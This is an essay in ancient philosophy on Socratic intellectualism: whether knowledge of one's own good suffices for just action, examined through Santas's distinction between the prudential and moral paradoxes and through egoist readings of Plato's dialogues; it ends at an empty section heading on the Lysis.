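# Prudential and moral intellectualism in Socratic ethics: does knowledge of the good serve oneself or others?

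## Socrates, happiness and the claim that virtue is knowledge

Socratic intellectualism is the view that knowledge of the good is enough for acting well, so that people act badly only out of ignorance. Plato gives the view to Socrates, the main speaker in most of his dialogues, and philosophers since Aristotle have argued about whether it is true and what "the good" means in it. Suppose a ruler who knows what is good for him wants a subject's field, and could seize it without provoking a revolt or having to answer for it. If Socrates is right, the ruler will act on his knowledge. That may mean that he treats the subject justly, or only that he looks after himself competently, in which case whether he takes the field depends on what his own good requires.

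In the *Gorgias*, Polus insists that even a child knows an unjust man can live well if he has enough wealth and power. Thrasymachus, a sophist (a paid teacher of rhetoric and other subjects in Athens), makes the same claim about the complete tyrant in the *Republic*. Socrates thinks that politics should serve the citizens. As Eric Brown explains in *Plato on Well-Being*, Socrates also suggests that a ruler who understood well-being correctly would see no deep conflict between the citizens' good and his own. Thrasymachus and his allies think that a ruler who took that view would give up some of life's greatest advantages.

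### The man and the character

Socrates lived in Athens from 469 to 399 BCE, when a jury condemned him to death for impiety. He wrote nothing, and the people who wrote about him disagree. In a comedy of 423, Aristophanes made him the head of a school where young men learn to dodge their debts. Xenophon, a soldier and historian, portrays a practical adviser with opinions on moneymaking and estate management. Debra Nails and Sara Monoson, in the *Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy*'s *Socrates*, point out that Xenophon knew about those subjects and Socrates did not, so the advice may well be Xenophon's own. Plato was about twenty-five at the time of the trial and had probably known Socrates most of his life, but he was writing philosophical drama and felt free to shape Socrates as a character. Aristotle reached Athens only in 367 and could have found most of what he reports about Socrates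 in Plato.

For some decades, many scholars accepted Gregory Vlastos's argument that Plato's earliest dialogues preserve the philosophy of the historical Socrates and that Plato's own doctrines appear later. The argument needs a reliable order of composition, and critics such as John Cooper replied that nobody has one that doesn't depend on a prior reading of the dialogues. According to David Wolfsdorf's *The Ethical Philosophy of the Historical Socrates* (2020), most leading scholars now reject Vlastos's case. Wolfsdorf himself thinks we can say fairly little about Socrates: ethics was at the centre of his philosophy, he took himself to have some experience of the divine, he worked by reasoned argument, and he held that knowledge of some kind, as a condition of the soul, is centrally responsible for living well. The last of these is at least the beginning of intellectualism, though it leaves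 the details open.

The Socrates discussed here is therefore the character in Plato's shorter ethical dialogues (the *Apology*, *Crito*, *Protagoras*, *Euthydemus* and others) and in the similar *Gorgias* and first book of the *Republic*. Xenophon and Aristotle provide further evidence. Even this character is not entirely consistent. He supports hedonism, the view that pleasure is the good, in the *Protagoras* and opposes it in the *Gorgias*. *Plato's Shorter Ethical Works*, in the *Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy*, also warns that he talks largely in questions, so a claim of his may be a move in refuting someone and not his settled opinion. Importantly, he treats the soul as a unity in the shorter works, whereas in *Republic* 2–10 he divides it into parts, so one part can overrule another.

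### Eudaimonia and aretē

Our ruler knows how to get what the Greeks called *eudaimonia*. Translators usually write "happiness", which is misleading if it suggests a mood, because calling someone *eudaimōn* meant that his life was going well. Wolfsdorf argues that in its oldest uses the word meant the favour of a divinity. By the late fifth century its most common meaning in prose was simply well-being, and people who used it generally had wealth in mind, though wealth was never part of the meaning. Democritus could write that poverty in a democracy is preferable to "so-called" eudaimonia among dictators. When the critic Antiphon mocks Xenophon's Socrates for his poor food and his one cloak, Socrates answers that to have no wants is divine. So Socrates and Polus can agree that everyone wants eudaimonia and still disagree about nearly everything it consists of.

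Eudaimonism is the view that a person's own eudaimonia is the final end of their rational action, for the sake of which they do everything else. The plainest text for it is a question Socrates asks the boy Cleinias in Plato's *Euthydemus* (278e). "Do all we human beings wish to prosper?" he asks, in W. R. M. Lamb's translation, and at once apologises for asking anything so silly. Cleinias answers that everyone in the world does. In Benjamin Jowett's translation, the question is whether all men desire happiness. The Greek phrase is *eu prattein*, "to do well", which, like the English, can mean both faring well and acting well. Neither translation keeps this double meaning, which matters because someone who grants that everybody wants to fare well, as Polus readily would, has not yet granted that everybody wants to act well.

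To work out how to get what everyone wants, Socrates and Cleinias first list the goods that seem to make a life go well: riches, health, good looks, good birth, distinction in one's city, then temperance, justice, bravery and wisdom. Socrates remarks that someone might dispute whether the virtues are goods. He then argues that a good benefits its owner only if he uses it, and uses it rightly, which takes wisdom. Great power, for example, harms a fool who has it. Socrates concludes that everything else is in itself indifferent and that "wisdom is the only good, and ignorance the only evil".

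An obvious reply is that wisdom with nothing to use is no better than wealth with nobody wise to use it. Brown suggests that Socrates could answer by separating causes from necessary conditions. For example, the cobbler makes the shoe, although he cannot make it without leather. Brown also offers a version that depends less on odd views about causation. Wealth and power are good only if someone uses them wisely, and when a person acts for the sake of a conditional good, we can always ask what makes it worth pursuing here and now. An ultimate end is supposed to leave no such question open. This second version is better, and I think most readers would agree, but it gives wisdom a special standing without showing what a wise ruler would do about the field.

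The claim at 278e that everyone wishes to do well is also weaker than eudaimonism, because it does not entail that people wish for everything else for the sake of doing well. Brown cites the *Symposium* (204e–205a) alongside the *Euthydemus* for the stronger claim, and he reports that Plato's characters all accept that, at least on reflection, our other goals are subordinate to doing well. Even Thrasymachus and Callicles, who champions unrestrained appetite in the *Gorgias*, readily accept this. The assumption seems to have been general in Greek ethics. Christopher Bobonich, in *Socrates and Eudaimonia* (2011), quotes the Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick, who thought that the Greeks assumed "on all sides" that a rational individual would make his own good his supreme aim.

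Wolfsdorf doubts that this is true of the historical Socrates. He presumes that Socrates valued well-being supremely, but sees no reason to believe that Socrates explicitly made it the governing principle of an ethical theory. He bases this partly on word counts. *Eudaimonia* and its relatives appear six times among philosophers of the fifth and early fourth centuries outside Socrates' circle, four of them in Democritus, and twenty-five times in Xenophon's Socratic writings alone. Wolfsdorf guesses that Socrates' followers took up the word because it suited a poor man who said that a divine sign (a *daimonion*) guided him, and whose poverty they had to defend against the jokes of the comic poets. He allows that Socrates may have used it in the same way himself, and calls the suggestion speculative. He does find that Socrates as a character in both Plato and Xenophon is explicitly a eudaimonist.

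*Aretē*, the other Greek word that needs care, is translated as "virtue" or "excellence". It means whatever makes a thing good of its kind, and Lander University's *Introduction to Ethical Studies* compares it to the way a tool performs its proper function. Socrates' contemporaries used the word for any excellence that leads to success. Socrates applies it to the soul, for which virtue is what health is for the body, and the virtues that interest him most are courage, piety, wisdom, temperance and justice. Unlike "virtue" as English speakers tend to hear it, *aretē* doesn't imply a benefit to other people, and a tyrant's admirer could use it of the tyrant. Of the five virtues, justice most plainly concerns how a person treats others, so whether justice is really a form of knowledge matters most to this debate.

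### Knowing the good and doing it

Socrates often speaks as though virtue is knowledge. His model is expertise (*technē*), such as a doctor's or a navigator's, and he tends to treat virtue as expertise in living. When an expert fails at the job, we infer that he did not know something. If virtue is like that, a person who does wrong shows ignorance of what is good. In Xenophon's *Memorabilia*, Socrates argues that just actions are beautiful and good, and that anyone who knows the beautiful and good will never choose anything else. He concludes that justice and every other virtue is wisdom. Aristotle similarly reports in the *Eudemian Ethics* that Socrates thought "knowing justice and being just must go together", as learning geometry makes one a geometer. Plato's evidence is less clear, because several dialogues move towards defining a virtue as knowledge and then end in an impasse. Plato's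 Socrates also seriously doubts whether anyone can teach virtue, which is odd if it is an expertise. Xenophon, too, has Socrates say that people differ in courage by nature, though learning and practice increase it.

Intellectualism implies that no one acts against what they know to be best, yet most people think they have sometimes done so. The ruler thinks he knows that another jug of wine tonight will ruin tomorrow, and he drinks it anyway. Acting against one's better judgment is called *akrasia* in Greek, often translated "weakness of will". Socrates denies that it happens. Aristotle reports him as thinking it strange that a man should have knowledge and let something else "drag him about like a slave". Socrates accepts that people do wrong under the influence of passion or pleasure, but denies that they know better at the time. On Brown's reading of the *Protagoras*, pleasure and fear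 move us by making a course of action appear good or bad for us, whereas knowledge comes from measuring those appearances and settling how things really are. Once a person has settled the matter, no contrary appearance remains to move them. The ruler has at best an opinion about tomorrow, which he abandons when the wine in front of him appears good.

That answer sets a very high standard for knowledge, and a critic may object that it is true by definition, since any lapse will count as proof that the person never really knew. Socrates also may not mean it, and may instead be drawing out an unwelcome consequence of Protagoras' own claim that virtue is teachable. Roslyn Weiss, in *The Socratic Paradox and Its Enemies*, reads the paradoxes generally as his way of opposing the sophists, who thought just people were fools. Even on her reading, though, he believes that wrongdoing fails to bring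 the happiness everyone wants. The sources on Socrates also do not fully agree. Wolfsdorf finds that Xenophon elsewhere recognises akrasia and so sees a separate value in self-control.

### Egoism and selfishness

Because Socrates talks so much about one's own good, many modern readers call him an egoist. The *Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy*'s *Egoism* (2002) distinguishes two main uses of the word. Psychological egoism is the descriptive thesis that each person has only one ultimate aim, their own welfare. Ethical egoism is the normative thesis that an action is morally required if, only if, and because it maximises the agent's self-interest. One can hold either without the other. Rational egoism is the same as ethical egoism, but with an "ought" that is not specifically moral. Plato's characters pass quickly from descriptive claims to normative ones. Cleinias agrees that everyone wants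 to do well, and Socrates regularly assumes that one should act for the sake of one's own well-being.

Pursuing self-interest is not always selfish in the everyday sense. If "self-interest" just means getting what one most wants, then a soldier who throws himself on a grenade to save his comrades pursues his self-interest, as does one who pushes a comrade onto it to save himself, but nobody would call them equally selfish. To make a substantial claim, a psychological egoist has to say that the first soldier was ultimately seeking his own welfare, perhaps by escaping years of guilt. Experimental evidence goes against that sort of explanation. The psychologist Daniel Batson found that people who feel strong empathy help more, and continue to help even when they can easily escape the unpleasant feeling or believe nobody will find out if they refuse. An argument that depends on psychological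 egoism therefore has a premise that is probably false of human beings.

An egoist need not be selfish. Richard Kraut, in *Egoism and altruism* (1998), describes an ancient form of egoism on which a person's good consists largely or entirely in acting virtuously. A ruler who was this kind of egoist would pursue his own good by governing justly. Scholars dispute whether Socrates was a psychological egoist, and his denial of akrasia (weakness of will) does not settle the question. Psychological egoism is compatible with akrasia, because someone who drinks wine against his better judgment may still have his own welfare as his only ultimate aim and fail to act on it. Conversely, someone could care about a friend for the friend's own sake and still never act against what he knew to be best for himself, if his friend's good and his own never conflicted.

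### The two theses

Prudential intellectualism is the thesis that no one who knows what is best for themselves acts against it. Moral intellectualism is the thesis that knowledge is enough for virtue, which here means above all treating others justly. Scholars usually call them the "prudential paradox" and the "moral paradox", following Gerasimos Santas, who distinguished them in *The Socratic Paradoxes* (1964). They are paradoxes in the sense that they go against common opinion.

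Thomas Brickhouse and Nicholas Smith, in *The "prudential paradox"* (2010), give a stronger version of that paradox, in which no one acts even against a *belief* about what is best for them, all things considered, while they hold it. In their version of the moral paradox, no one voluntarily does what is unjust. This comes close to moral intellectualism because Socrates generally treats what people do in ignorance as involuntary. If knowledge is enough for justice, then whoever acts unjustly acts in ignorance, and so involuntarily.

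Brickhouse and Smith add that the moral paradox depends crucially on the prudential one. But the moral paradox does not follow from the prudential one alone. Given only the prudential thesis, the ruler seizes his subject's field if he knows that seizing it is best for himself. The subject is safe only if robbing him would leave the ruler worse off.

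## How the moral thesis is derived from the prudential one

Socrates thinks that seizing the subject's field would leave the ruler worse off, and he thinks the same about every unjust act. Santas argued in his 1964 article that Plato derives the moral thesis from the prudential one by adding this belief. On his reading, Socrates claims only that people who know an act is unjust will avoid it if they also know that acting unjustly is bad for them.

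### Good things and just things

Santas's evidence starts with Plato's vocabulary. When Socrates argues that people don't knowingly go against their own good, he talks about *agatha* and *kaka*, things that are good or bad for someone. When he claims that nobody willingly does wrong, he talks about *dikaia* and *adika*, just and unjust things. A fever or a bankruptcy is a *kakon* without being wicked, but English translations blur the difference. In Lamb's version of the *Meno*, Socrates asks whether "a man knows the evil to be evil, and still desires it", which a modern reader is likely to take as a question about wickedness.

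Plato also treats the two pairs of words differently in argument. He assumes that *agatha* (good things) benefit whoever has them, and Meno agrees at once that bad things harm the person who gets them. But Plato argues at length that justice benefits the just person, against opponents such as Polus, who laughs at the idea in the *Gorgias*. Socrates would have nothing to prove to Polus if "just" simply meant "good for the person who does it".

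A passage just after the argument about desire in the *Meno* supports the same conclusion. Meno counts health, wealth, gold and silver, honours and offices of state as good things. Socrates asks whether acquiring them is virtue even when someone acquires them unjustly. Meno says that it would then be vice, and agrees that going without gold is virtue when getting it would be unjust. So Meno treats gold as a good (*agathon*) whether or not its owner acquired it justly.

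The vocabulary alone doesn't settle the matter, because other words connect the two groups. Meno first speaks of "fine" or "honourable" things (*kala*), a term of moral approval as well as of beauty, and he doesn't object when Socrates replaces it with "good things". Polus, by contrast, thinks that doing wrong is more shameful than suffering it but denies that it is worse for the person who does it. Plato's characters therefore already disagree about whether one can infer "bad for the agent" from "shameful", and I think this disagreement is better evidence for Santas than the word counts alone.

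### What people desire

Meno proposes that virtue is desiring fine things and being able to get them. Socrates thinks the part about desire adds nothing, since everyone desires good things. Meno disagrees, saying that some people desire bad things because they mistake them for good ones, and others desire them while knowing they are bad.

Socrates replies that anyone who desires a bad thing because he mistakes it for a good one desires something good. But someone who knows that a thing is bad must know that it will harm him. Meno agrees that harm makes people miserable, that miserable people are unhappy, and that nobody wishes to be miserable and unhappy. They conclude that nobody desires what is bad.

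This looks inconsistent, because Socrates has just allowed that some people desire things that are in fact bad. Santas removes the inconsistency by distinguishing the intended object of a desire from its actual object. Suppose a sick man reaches for a cup of hemlock, thinking it contains medicine. The actual object of his desire is the cup of hemlock he is reaching for, and the intended object is the medicine he thinks it holds. Socrates can accept that the actual objects of people's desires are often bad for them. He denies only that anyone desires a thing *as* something bad for them.

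People do choose things they know to be unpleasant. In the *Gorgias*, Socrates says that a patient wishes for health and not for the nasty medicine, and that a merchant wishes for wealth and not for the dangers of the voyage. He then argues that rulers likewise kill or banish people, or confiscate their property, because they think it is better for themselves. Polus agrees, and this gives Santas the premise that people who act unjustly are after something they regard as good for themselves.

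Socrates tells Polus that a tyrant who kills someone, thinking it better for himself when it is really worse, does what he thinks fit but not what he wishes. Rachana Kamtekar, in *Plato on the Attribution of Conative Attitudes* (2006), asks how this fits with Socrates' other claim, that we desire the things we *think* are good. In the *Gorgias*, what we want seems to be the real good, whatever we think it is. The derivation of the moral thesis needs the claim about what people think good, since that is what predicts how they will act. The claim about the real good explains why Socrates says that a wrongdoer acts against his will even when he has planned the crime for months.

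Some scholars read the *Meno* passage differently from Santas. Brickhouse and Smith, in their chapter of *A Companion to Plato* (2006), point out that Socrates begins with the verb *epithumein*, "to desire", and changes to *boulesthai*, "to wish", when he asks whether anyone wants to be miserable. Greek speakers could use the two interchangeably, but Plato and Aristotle sometimes keep *epithumein* for appetites that ignore what is good for us and *boulesthai* for rational desire. If Socrates does so here, he shows only that nobody has a *rational* desire for what is bad. Someone might still have an appetite for it, and the passage would not show whether he could act on that appetite against his better judgment. Brickhouse and Smith admit that the text is too short to decide between the readings, and they think the case for Socrates' denial of akrasia has to come from the *Protagoras*.

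The argument begins with ordinary people ("the many"), who believe that a man can know what is best for him and still be overcome by pleasure. On Brickhouse and Smith's account, Socrates gets them to agree that pleasure is the only good and pain the only evil, and that a near pleasure differs from a distant one only in amount. Someone who takes the near pleasure at the cost of greater pains later has then exchanged more good for less, and the many can no longer explain his choice by saying that near pleasures have a special pull. Socrates explains that the person measured wrongly, because near pleasures look bigger than they are, much as near objects do. He concludes that nobody who knows or believes that a better course is open to him continues with the worse one.

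Scholars disagree about whether Socrates himself accepts the hedonism in this argument, and the many could give it up. But the derivation depends only on his conclusion about action, which again concerns what is better or worse for the agent and does not mention justice.

### The argument in steps

With the prudential thesis in place, the argument runs as follows.

1. People desire only what they take to be good for them, so someone who knows that one course is better for him than another will take it if he can.
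2. People who act unjustly do so for the sake of things they take to be good for them, such as money or power.
3. Acting justly always benefits the agent and acting unjustly always harms the agent, so acting justly is always the better course.
4. Therefore, whoever knows which acts are just, and also knows that acting justly is always better for the agent, will act justly.

Step 3, the benefit premise, has to be a strong claim. If injustice harmed the agent but a large enough profit could make up for the harm, a well-informed person would sometimes take the profit. Socrates tells Polus that doing wrong is the greatest of evils, which would rule this out. Polus's admission that doing wrong is worse than suffering it doesn't quite go that far, because a man with a chance to steal can usually decline without being wronged, so his choice is not between the two.

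The conclusion would follow without step 2, but step 2 explains why ignorance is the right diagnosis of people who do wrong. If some of them loved injustice for its own sake, they might still love it after learning that it harms them. According to Socrates, none of them do. They want what injustice gets them, such as money, and put up with the injustice as the merchant puts up with the voyage.

Anyone who acts unjustly therefore lacks at least one of the two pieces of knowledge and so, by Socrates' usual standard, acts against his will. In the *Gorgias* (509d–e), Socrates asks Callicles whether not wishing to do wrong is enough to keep a man from doing it, or whether he also needs some power or art. If all wrongdoers act against their will, not wishing to do wrong cannot be enough, because wrongdoers don't wish it either. They must lack something that a person can learn.

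### Gold left in a man's care

The two pieces of knowledge are logically independent, so someone can have either without the other. Santas illustrates this with a man deciding whether to embezzle gold left in his care. The case comes from the *Republic* (442e–443a), where Socrates has just defined justice as each part of the soul doing its own work. He checks the definition against what he calls commonplace tests, the first of which is whether a man with such a soul would embezzle a deposit of gold or silver. Glaucon says nobody would think so.

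| Does he know that keeping the gold is unjust? | Does he know that acting justly is always better for him? | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | He returns the gold. |
| Yes | No | He may keep it, if he thinks he will gain by it. |
| No | Yes | He may keep it, if he thinks that keeping it is just. |
| No | No | He may keep it for either reason, or for both. |

The man who knows that returning the gold is just, and that what is just is always better for the agent, can work out that returning it is better for him. He then knows his own good in this case, and it follows from the prudential thesis that he acts on that knowledge.

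Suppose instead that he knows the gold isn't his, but thinks that honesty is only for people who can't get away with dishonesty. He may still return it, because he is afraid of the courts or wants the owner's business next year. But if the owner has died abroad and left no record of the deposit, then on the prudential thesis he will keep it. He already knows that embezzlement is unjust, so to change his mind he would have to learn that it is bad for him.

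A man might be convinced that justice always pays, but also think that justice means helping one's friends and harming one's enemies, as Polemarchus argues in the first book of the *Republic*. If the owner of the gold is an enemy, this man may keep it and consider himself just. He is mistaken about which acts are just, so telling him that justice pays would only make him more determined to keep it.

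A man who is ignorant on both counts may keep the gold for either of these reasons. He may also give it back, perhaps because he has a true belief that falls short of knowledge, is too timid to steal, or dislikes the trouble of hiding it. The derivation shows that the two pieces of knowledge together are enough for just action, but not that they are necessary for it.

### Moral weakness

Most of us think we know of people who have done what they knew to be wrong. A clerk who takes money from the till, for example, may know that theft is unjust and feel ashamed while he does it. Philosophers call this moral weakness. It refutes the claim that knowing an act to be unjust is enough to prevent a person from doing it, which critics have often attributed to Socrates.

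If Santas is right, the clerk who steals is not a counterexample to Socrates, because he very likely thinks the money makes him better off. He would be a counterexample only if he knew that the act was unjust and that injustice always leaves him worse off, and stole anyway. He would then be acting against what he knows is good for him, which is a failure of prudence as well as of morality. Using him against Socrates therefore requires attacking the prudential thesis.

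The suspicion that this is just a convenient way to disqualify every counterexample had some force in the case of the man who drinks another jug of wine, since he would insist that he knew about the hangover. It has less force in the clerk's case. Plenty of people who know that stealing is wrong deny, when asked, that honesty always pays, so we don't have to invent their ignorance to save the theory.

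The answer does not yet account for changes of mind. A man may be sure at noon that he will be better off returning the gold, and think otherwise at midnight with the gold on the table. Brickhouse and Smith distinguish two positions Socrates might hold. He might deny only that people act against what they think best at that moment, in which case the man's knowledge could still give way to a false belief before midnight. Or he might hold, as Terry Penner argues, that knowledge never gives way like this, although mere belief does. Brickhouse and Smith favour Penner's view, because Socrates praises the strength of knowledge and says that the art of measurement would save our lives. This praise would be hard to understand if belief were just as good while it lasted and knowledge lasted no longer. Penner's view also makes the moral thesis much more useful to the owner of the gold, who wants to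 know what will happen over the whole year that he is away.

They also ask what makes a belief give way. Nearness can't fully explain it, because their dieter turns down a slice of chocolate cake and eats it a little later, though the cake has been in front of him the whole time. Following Daniel Devereux, they suggest that a non-rational appetite can change what a person believes to be good, though he always acts on the belief he ends up with. They go further than Devereux and argue that a strong appetite prevents proper deliberation, so nobody can have moral knowledge while such an appetite lasts. Teaching a greedy man both facts about the gold would therefore not make him reliable unless he first brought his greed under control. This adds a demanding but, I think, plausible condition to the derivation.

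### Archelaus and what Polus admitted

Polus' favourite example of a happy wrongdoer is Archelaus, who seized the throne of Macedonia in 413 BCE. In Polus' account (*Gorgias* 470d–471d), Archelaus was the son of a slave woman and had no claim to the throne. He invited his uncle Alcetas, who was also his legal master, to stay with him, got Alcetas and his son drunk, drove them away at night and murdered them. He then threw the rightful heir, a boy of about seven, into a well, and told the boy's mother that her son had fallen in while chasing a goose. Polus adds with heavy sarcasm that Archelaus must be the most wretched man in Macedonia.

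The ignorance that would explain a man like Archelaus is ignorance of what injustice does to him. Socrates doesn't suggest that Archelaus thought the murders were just, though this would be the place to do so if he believed that people do wrong only because they don't know that what they are doing is wrong. The story would also make that hard to believe, since Archelaus lied about the boy's death. When Socrates says that Archelaus is wretched if he is unjust, Polus replies that he is obviously unjust, and they go on to argue about whether an unjust man can be happy. At 472d Socrates says that Polus regards Archelaus as a wrongdoer and yet happy, which Socrates thinks is impossible. Polus shares Archelaus's ignorance, although he can see that the murders were unjust.

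A later remark gives Santas further support. In the *Gorgias* at 509e, Socrates reminds Callicles that he and Polus had been forced to admit that "no one does wrong of his own wish". Polus never agreed to that sentence. He agreed that people who kill or confiscate do so for the sake of some good, and that if the act turns out worse for them they haven't done what they wished. He agreed separately, some pages later, that doing wrong is a greater evil than suffering it. Socrates can claim that Polus accepted the moral thesis only by combining these admissions. The best explanation of his remark is that he thinks the thesis follows, as in the derivation above, from a claim about what people wish for and a claim about the harm of injustice.

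### What knowledge of one's own good secures

Without the benefit premise, a man who knows his own good treats the gold as the ruler treats the field, and keeps it whenever keeping it would be better for him. His knowledge makes him a greater threat to the owner than a weak or muddled man, because he won't miss the opportunity or lose his nerve.

If the benefit premise is true, keeping the gold is never better for the man. If he had complete knowledge of his own good, he would then return it every time, perhaps without ever thinking about justice. But that justice and self-interest coincide would be a fact about justice, not a result of his knowledge, and the prudential thesis gives us no reason to believe it.

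Brickhouse and Smith state the two paradoxes a little differently from Santas. Their prudential paradox is about action, while Santas's begins with the claim that no one desires bad things. Santas's moral paradox also includes the claim that virtue is knowledge, while theirs is only the claim that no one does injustice voluntarily.

Their derivation in the *Companion* chapter is also shorter. Every action that is bad for the agent comes from a false belief, and every unjust action is bad for the agent, so every unjust action comes from a false belief. Their example is a tyrant who destroys a village in revenge. He knows people will hate him for it and his children will be in danger, and he decides it is worth it, but he has overlooked the damage to his own soul. Like Santas, they therefore think the tyrant is ignorant of how injustice harms him. They don't separately discuss the knowledge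 of which acts are just, but their argument allows for it, since the man who keeps his enemy's gold because he thinks it just also has a false belief about what is good for him. I find Santas's version more helpful because it shows that two people who commit the same injustice may need to learn quite different things.

Brickhouse and Smith call the chapter on the moral paradox in *Socratic Moral Psychology* "Wrongdoing and damage to the soul", which suggests where they think the difficulty lies. Natalie Hannan, in *The Socratic Paradoxes and Plato's Epistemology* (2021), observes that scholars usually take the relevant knowledge to be that an action is unjust and that unjust actions harm the agent. She thinks they have paid too little attention to what Plato means by knowledge, and to the word "voluntarily", which he never explains in depth.

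### Does knowing what justice is include knowing that it pays?

Someone may object that the two pieces of knowledge are not independent. Socrates sets a high standard for knowing what a virtue is, and he might say that a man who thinks justice is bad for him has not understood what justice is. An embezzler who expects to profit would then not know that he is acting unjustly. He would only have picked up the common opinion that embezzlement is unjust. Socrates seems to support this view at *Gorgias* 460, where he claims that whoever has learned what is just is himself just.

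Santas replies that Plato treats what justice is and whether it benefits the just person as separate questions. The order of discussion in the *Republic* supports him. By 443b Socrates has defined justice and confirmed the definition with the test about the gold. Only at 445a does he ask whether it is profitable to act justly even if nobody notices. He would not need to ask this if knowing what justice is already included knowing that it benefits the just person.

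The objector can point out that Glaucon immediately finds it ridiculous to ask whether justice is beneficial. Justice has turned out to be something like the health of the soul, and he thinks life with a ruined soul could not be worth living. So perhaps anyone who grasps the definition will see the benefit almost immediately. But Glaucon still has to infer the benefit, using a further belief about how much a healthy soul is worth. Polus has never heard the definition, yet he can tell that Archelaus acted unjustly, and the example of the gold requires only this ordinary ability to recognise unjust acts. We could reserve the phrase "knowledge of justice" for something that includes knowledge of its benefits, but the benefit premise would still have to be true, because nobody can know that justice is beneficial if it isn't.

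Santas concedes that the benefit premise appears to be false. S. Marc Cohen (1981), reviewing the later book in which Santas republished the article almost unchanged, reports that Santas also found a crucial flaw in one of the *Gorgias*' arguments about the harm of doing wrong. Some people seem to embezzle gold, escape detection and live comfortably on the proceeds. If some of them are better off, then nobody has ever known that justice is always better for the agent, and the moral thesis describes a kind of person who cannot exist. A man could still *believe* that justice is always better for him, and return the gold for that reason. But if he then learned what was actually best for him, he might keep it.

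## Readings on which everyone seeks only their own good

The derivation starts from the claim that people desire only what they take to be good for them. Suppose the man with the gold wants it to ransom his brother from pirates. He knows that keeping it is unjust and that injustice always leaves him worse off, but he keeps it anyway because he loves his brother. If that is possible, someone can have both pieces of knowledge Santas describes and still act unjustly. To rule this out, Socrates needs to hold that people ultimately want only their own good, or at least that they always choose it over someone else's when the two conflict.

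Psychological egoism rules out a man who keeps gold to bring his brother home while knowing that keeping it is worse for himself. An egoist will say that he must have expected to be better off with his brother home, so he didn't really know that keeping the gold was worse for him. Egoism would also explain why Socrates works so hard to convince Polus that wrongdoing doesn't benefit the wrongdoer. *Socrates on Goods and Happiness* (Klosko 1987) argues that because Socrates is a psychological egoist, he must think that people need to know that justice benefits them before they will behave justly.

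### Whose happiness?

Plato's characters agree that everyone wants happiness. Vlastos, in *Happiness and Virtue in Socrates' Moral Theory*, calls this happiness "strictly self-referential", meaning that it is the agent's own and nobody else's. He thinks the assumption was so deeply held that no one in Plato's works argues for it, though he admits a modern reader will find it "contestable in the extreme".

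Vlastos's evidence includes a small change of wording in the *Gorgias*. At 468b, Socrates says that when we walk, we do so because we think it better. A few lines later he says that we kill or banish people because we think it better *for us*. He gives no reason for adding the last two words, and Polus doesn't ask for one. At 469b, Socrates calls doing injustice the greatest of evils, and Vlastos points out that we have to supply "for the person who does it". At 468d, Socrates describes a tyrant who kills because he thinks it better for himself. This makes Vlastos's reading much more natural than one on which "for us" refers to a whole city, as when a jury executes a murderer for everyone's safety. The passage is less helpful about people in general, because Socrates is discussing orators and tyrants, whom Polus admires for getting what they want for themselves.

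Vlastos also relies on the *Symposium* (205a), where it makes no sense to ask why someone wants to be happy. He imagines one person repeatedly asking another why he wants something, until the other answers that it will make him happy and the questions stop. Happiness is the last reason a person could give if pressed, but he need not always be thinking about it. A woman who jumps into a river after a drowning child may think only about the child. Vlastos's principle still implies that, if she acts rationally, she has a further reason that involves her own happiness. Many people would give "the child was drowning" as their last reason and see nothing irrational in that.

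Diana Hoyos Valdés's survey of the debate, *Socrates on Egoism* (2013), mentions three other passages in which Socrates sounds like an egoist. In the *Euthydemus*, he asks Cleinias whether everyone wishes to do well; at *Meno* 78a, Meno agrees that nobody wishes to be miserable; and at *Protagoras* 356b, Socrates describes a person weighing pleasures against pains. The first two are weaker evidence for egoism than they seem. Everyone might wish to do well and have an equally basic wish for their friends to do well. And a man who gives up some of his own happiness for his brother needn't wish to be miserable.

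Hoyos Valdés sets out the argument for egoism in four steps: we do some things for the sake of other things, this chain ends in the good, the good is happiness, and the relevant happiness is that of the agent's own soul. Her separating the last step is helpful because Socrates often leaves it out. When he asks Callicles at *Gorgias* 499e whether the good is the end of all action, he doesn't say whose good he means.

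C. C. W. Taylor gives a better argument for the last step in *Platonic ethics*. Socrates asks how one should live in both the *Gorgias* and the first book of the *Republic*. Thrasymachus answers that one should escape the restraints of morality as far as possible and pursue one's own interest. Socrates thinks this is false, but he accepts it as an answer to his question, so he can't have been asking which life is morally best. Taylor concludes that he is asking which life is most worth living from the point of view of one's own interest.

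This shows how Socrates thinks a person should defend a way of life to a sceptic, not what moves people whenever they act. Someone who loved his friends for their own sake could still answer Thrasymachus on Thrasymachus' terms. It is also unclear why nobody argues for the assumption. Perhaps everybody shared it, as Vlastos believes, or perhaps Plato's characters never asked whether the desire for one's own happiness leaves room for any other ultimate desire. The texts give much stronger support to the claim that the happiness everyone wants is their own than to the claim that everyone wants nothing else. Sara Ahbel-Rappe and George Rudebusch, in *Neutralism in book i of the Republic*, both offer readings that do without the second claim.

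### Penner and Reshotko

Vlastos restricts the premise to rational acts, but Terry Penner and Naomi Reshotko do not. In *Inequality, Intention, and Ignorance* (2018), Penner says Socrates thinks that everyone who acts intentionally is seeking their own greatest available good over the rest of their life. Reshotko, whom Penner taught, says almost the same in *Socratic Virtue* (2006). According to the *Bryn Mawr Classical Review*'s review of the book (2007), she thinks that agents always want their own good and always do whatever they believe is the best means to it. The harms and benefits that ultimately count in their decisions are therefore always their own.

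On this theory, everyone has the same basic desire for their own good, and people behave differently only because they have different beliefs about how to satisfy it. If a thief comes to believe what an honest man believes about stealing, he will stop. This makes intellectualism almost unavoidable, since only belief could explain why one of them steals.

Reshotko also thinks that we desire what is really good for us, even when we are wrong about what that is. Suppose Critias drinks from a cup expecting wine, but it contains brackish water. Santas would call the water the actual object of his desire and the wine its intended object. On Reshotko's account, Critias wanted the wine, not the water, although drinking from the cup seemed best to him. In the same way, if murder harms the murderer, Archelaus never wanted to murder anyone, although doing so seemed best to him.

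That fits Socrates' remark that tyrants do what they think fit without doing what they wish, but it awkwardly separates desire from action. *Bryn Mawr Classical Review*'s review of *Plato's Lysis* (2006) raises this problem against Penner, who says that someone eating a cake that is bad for him acts on an incoherent desire both to eat the cake and to do what is best for him. The reviewer asks whether it wouldn't be simpler to say that he eats the cake because he wants to. It would, and that explanation is enough for the derivation.

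Reshotko's Socrates defines virtue as "the science of human advantage", the knowledge of what makes us happy. She thinks virtue and happiness are connected by something like a law of nature, which could have been otherwise, rather than by definition. The moral thesis would then depend on whether people who take other people's fields end up worse off, and one would have to find that out much as one finds out whether a diet is healthy. The reviewer of *Socratic Virtue* suspects that the texts are too thin to support a very precise account of how virtue and happiness are related, and this seems fair.

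### Love in the *Lysis*

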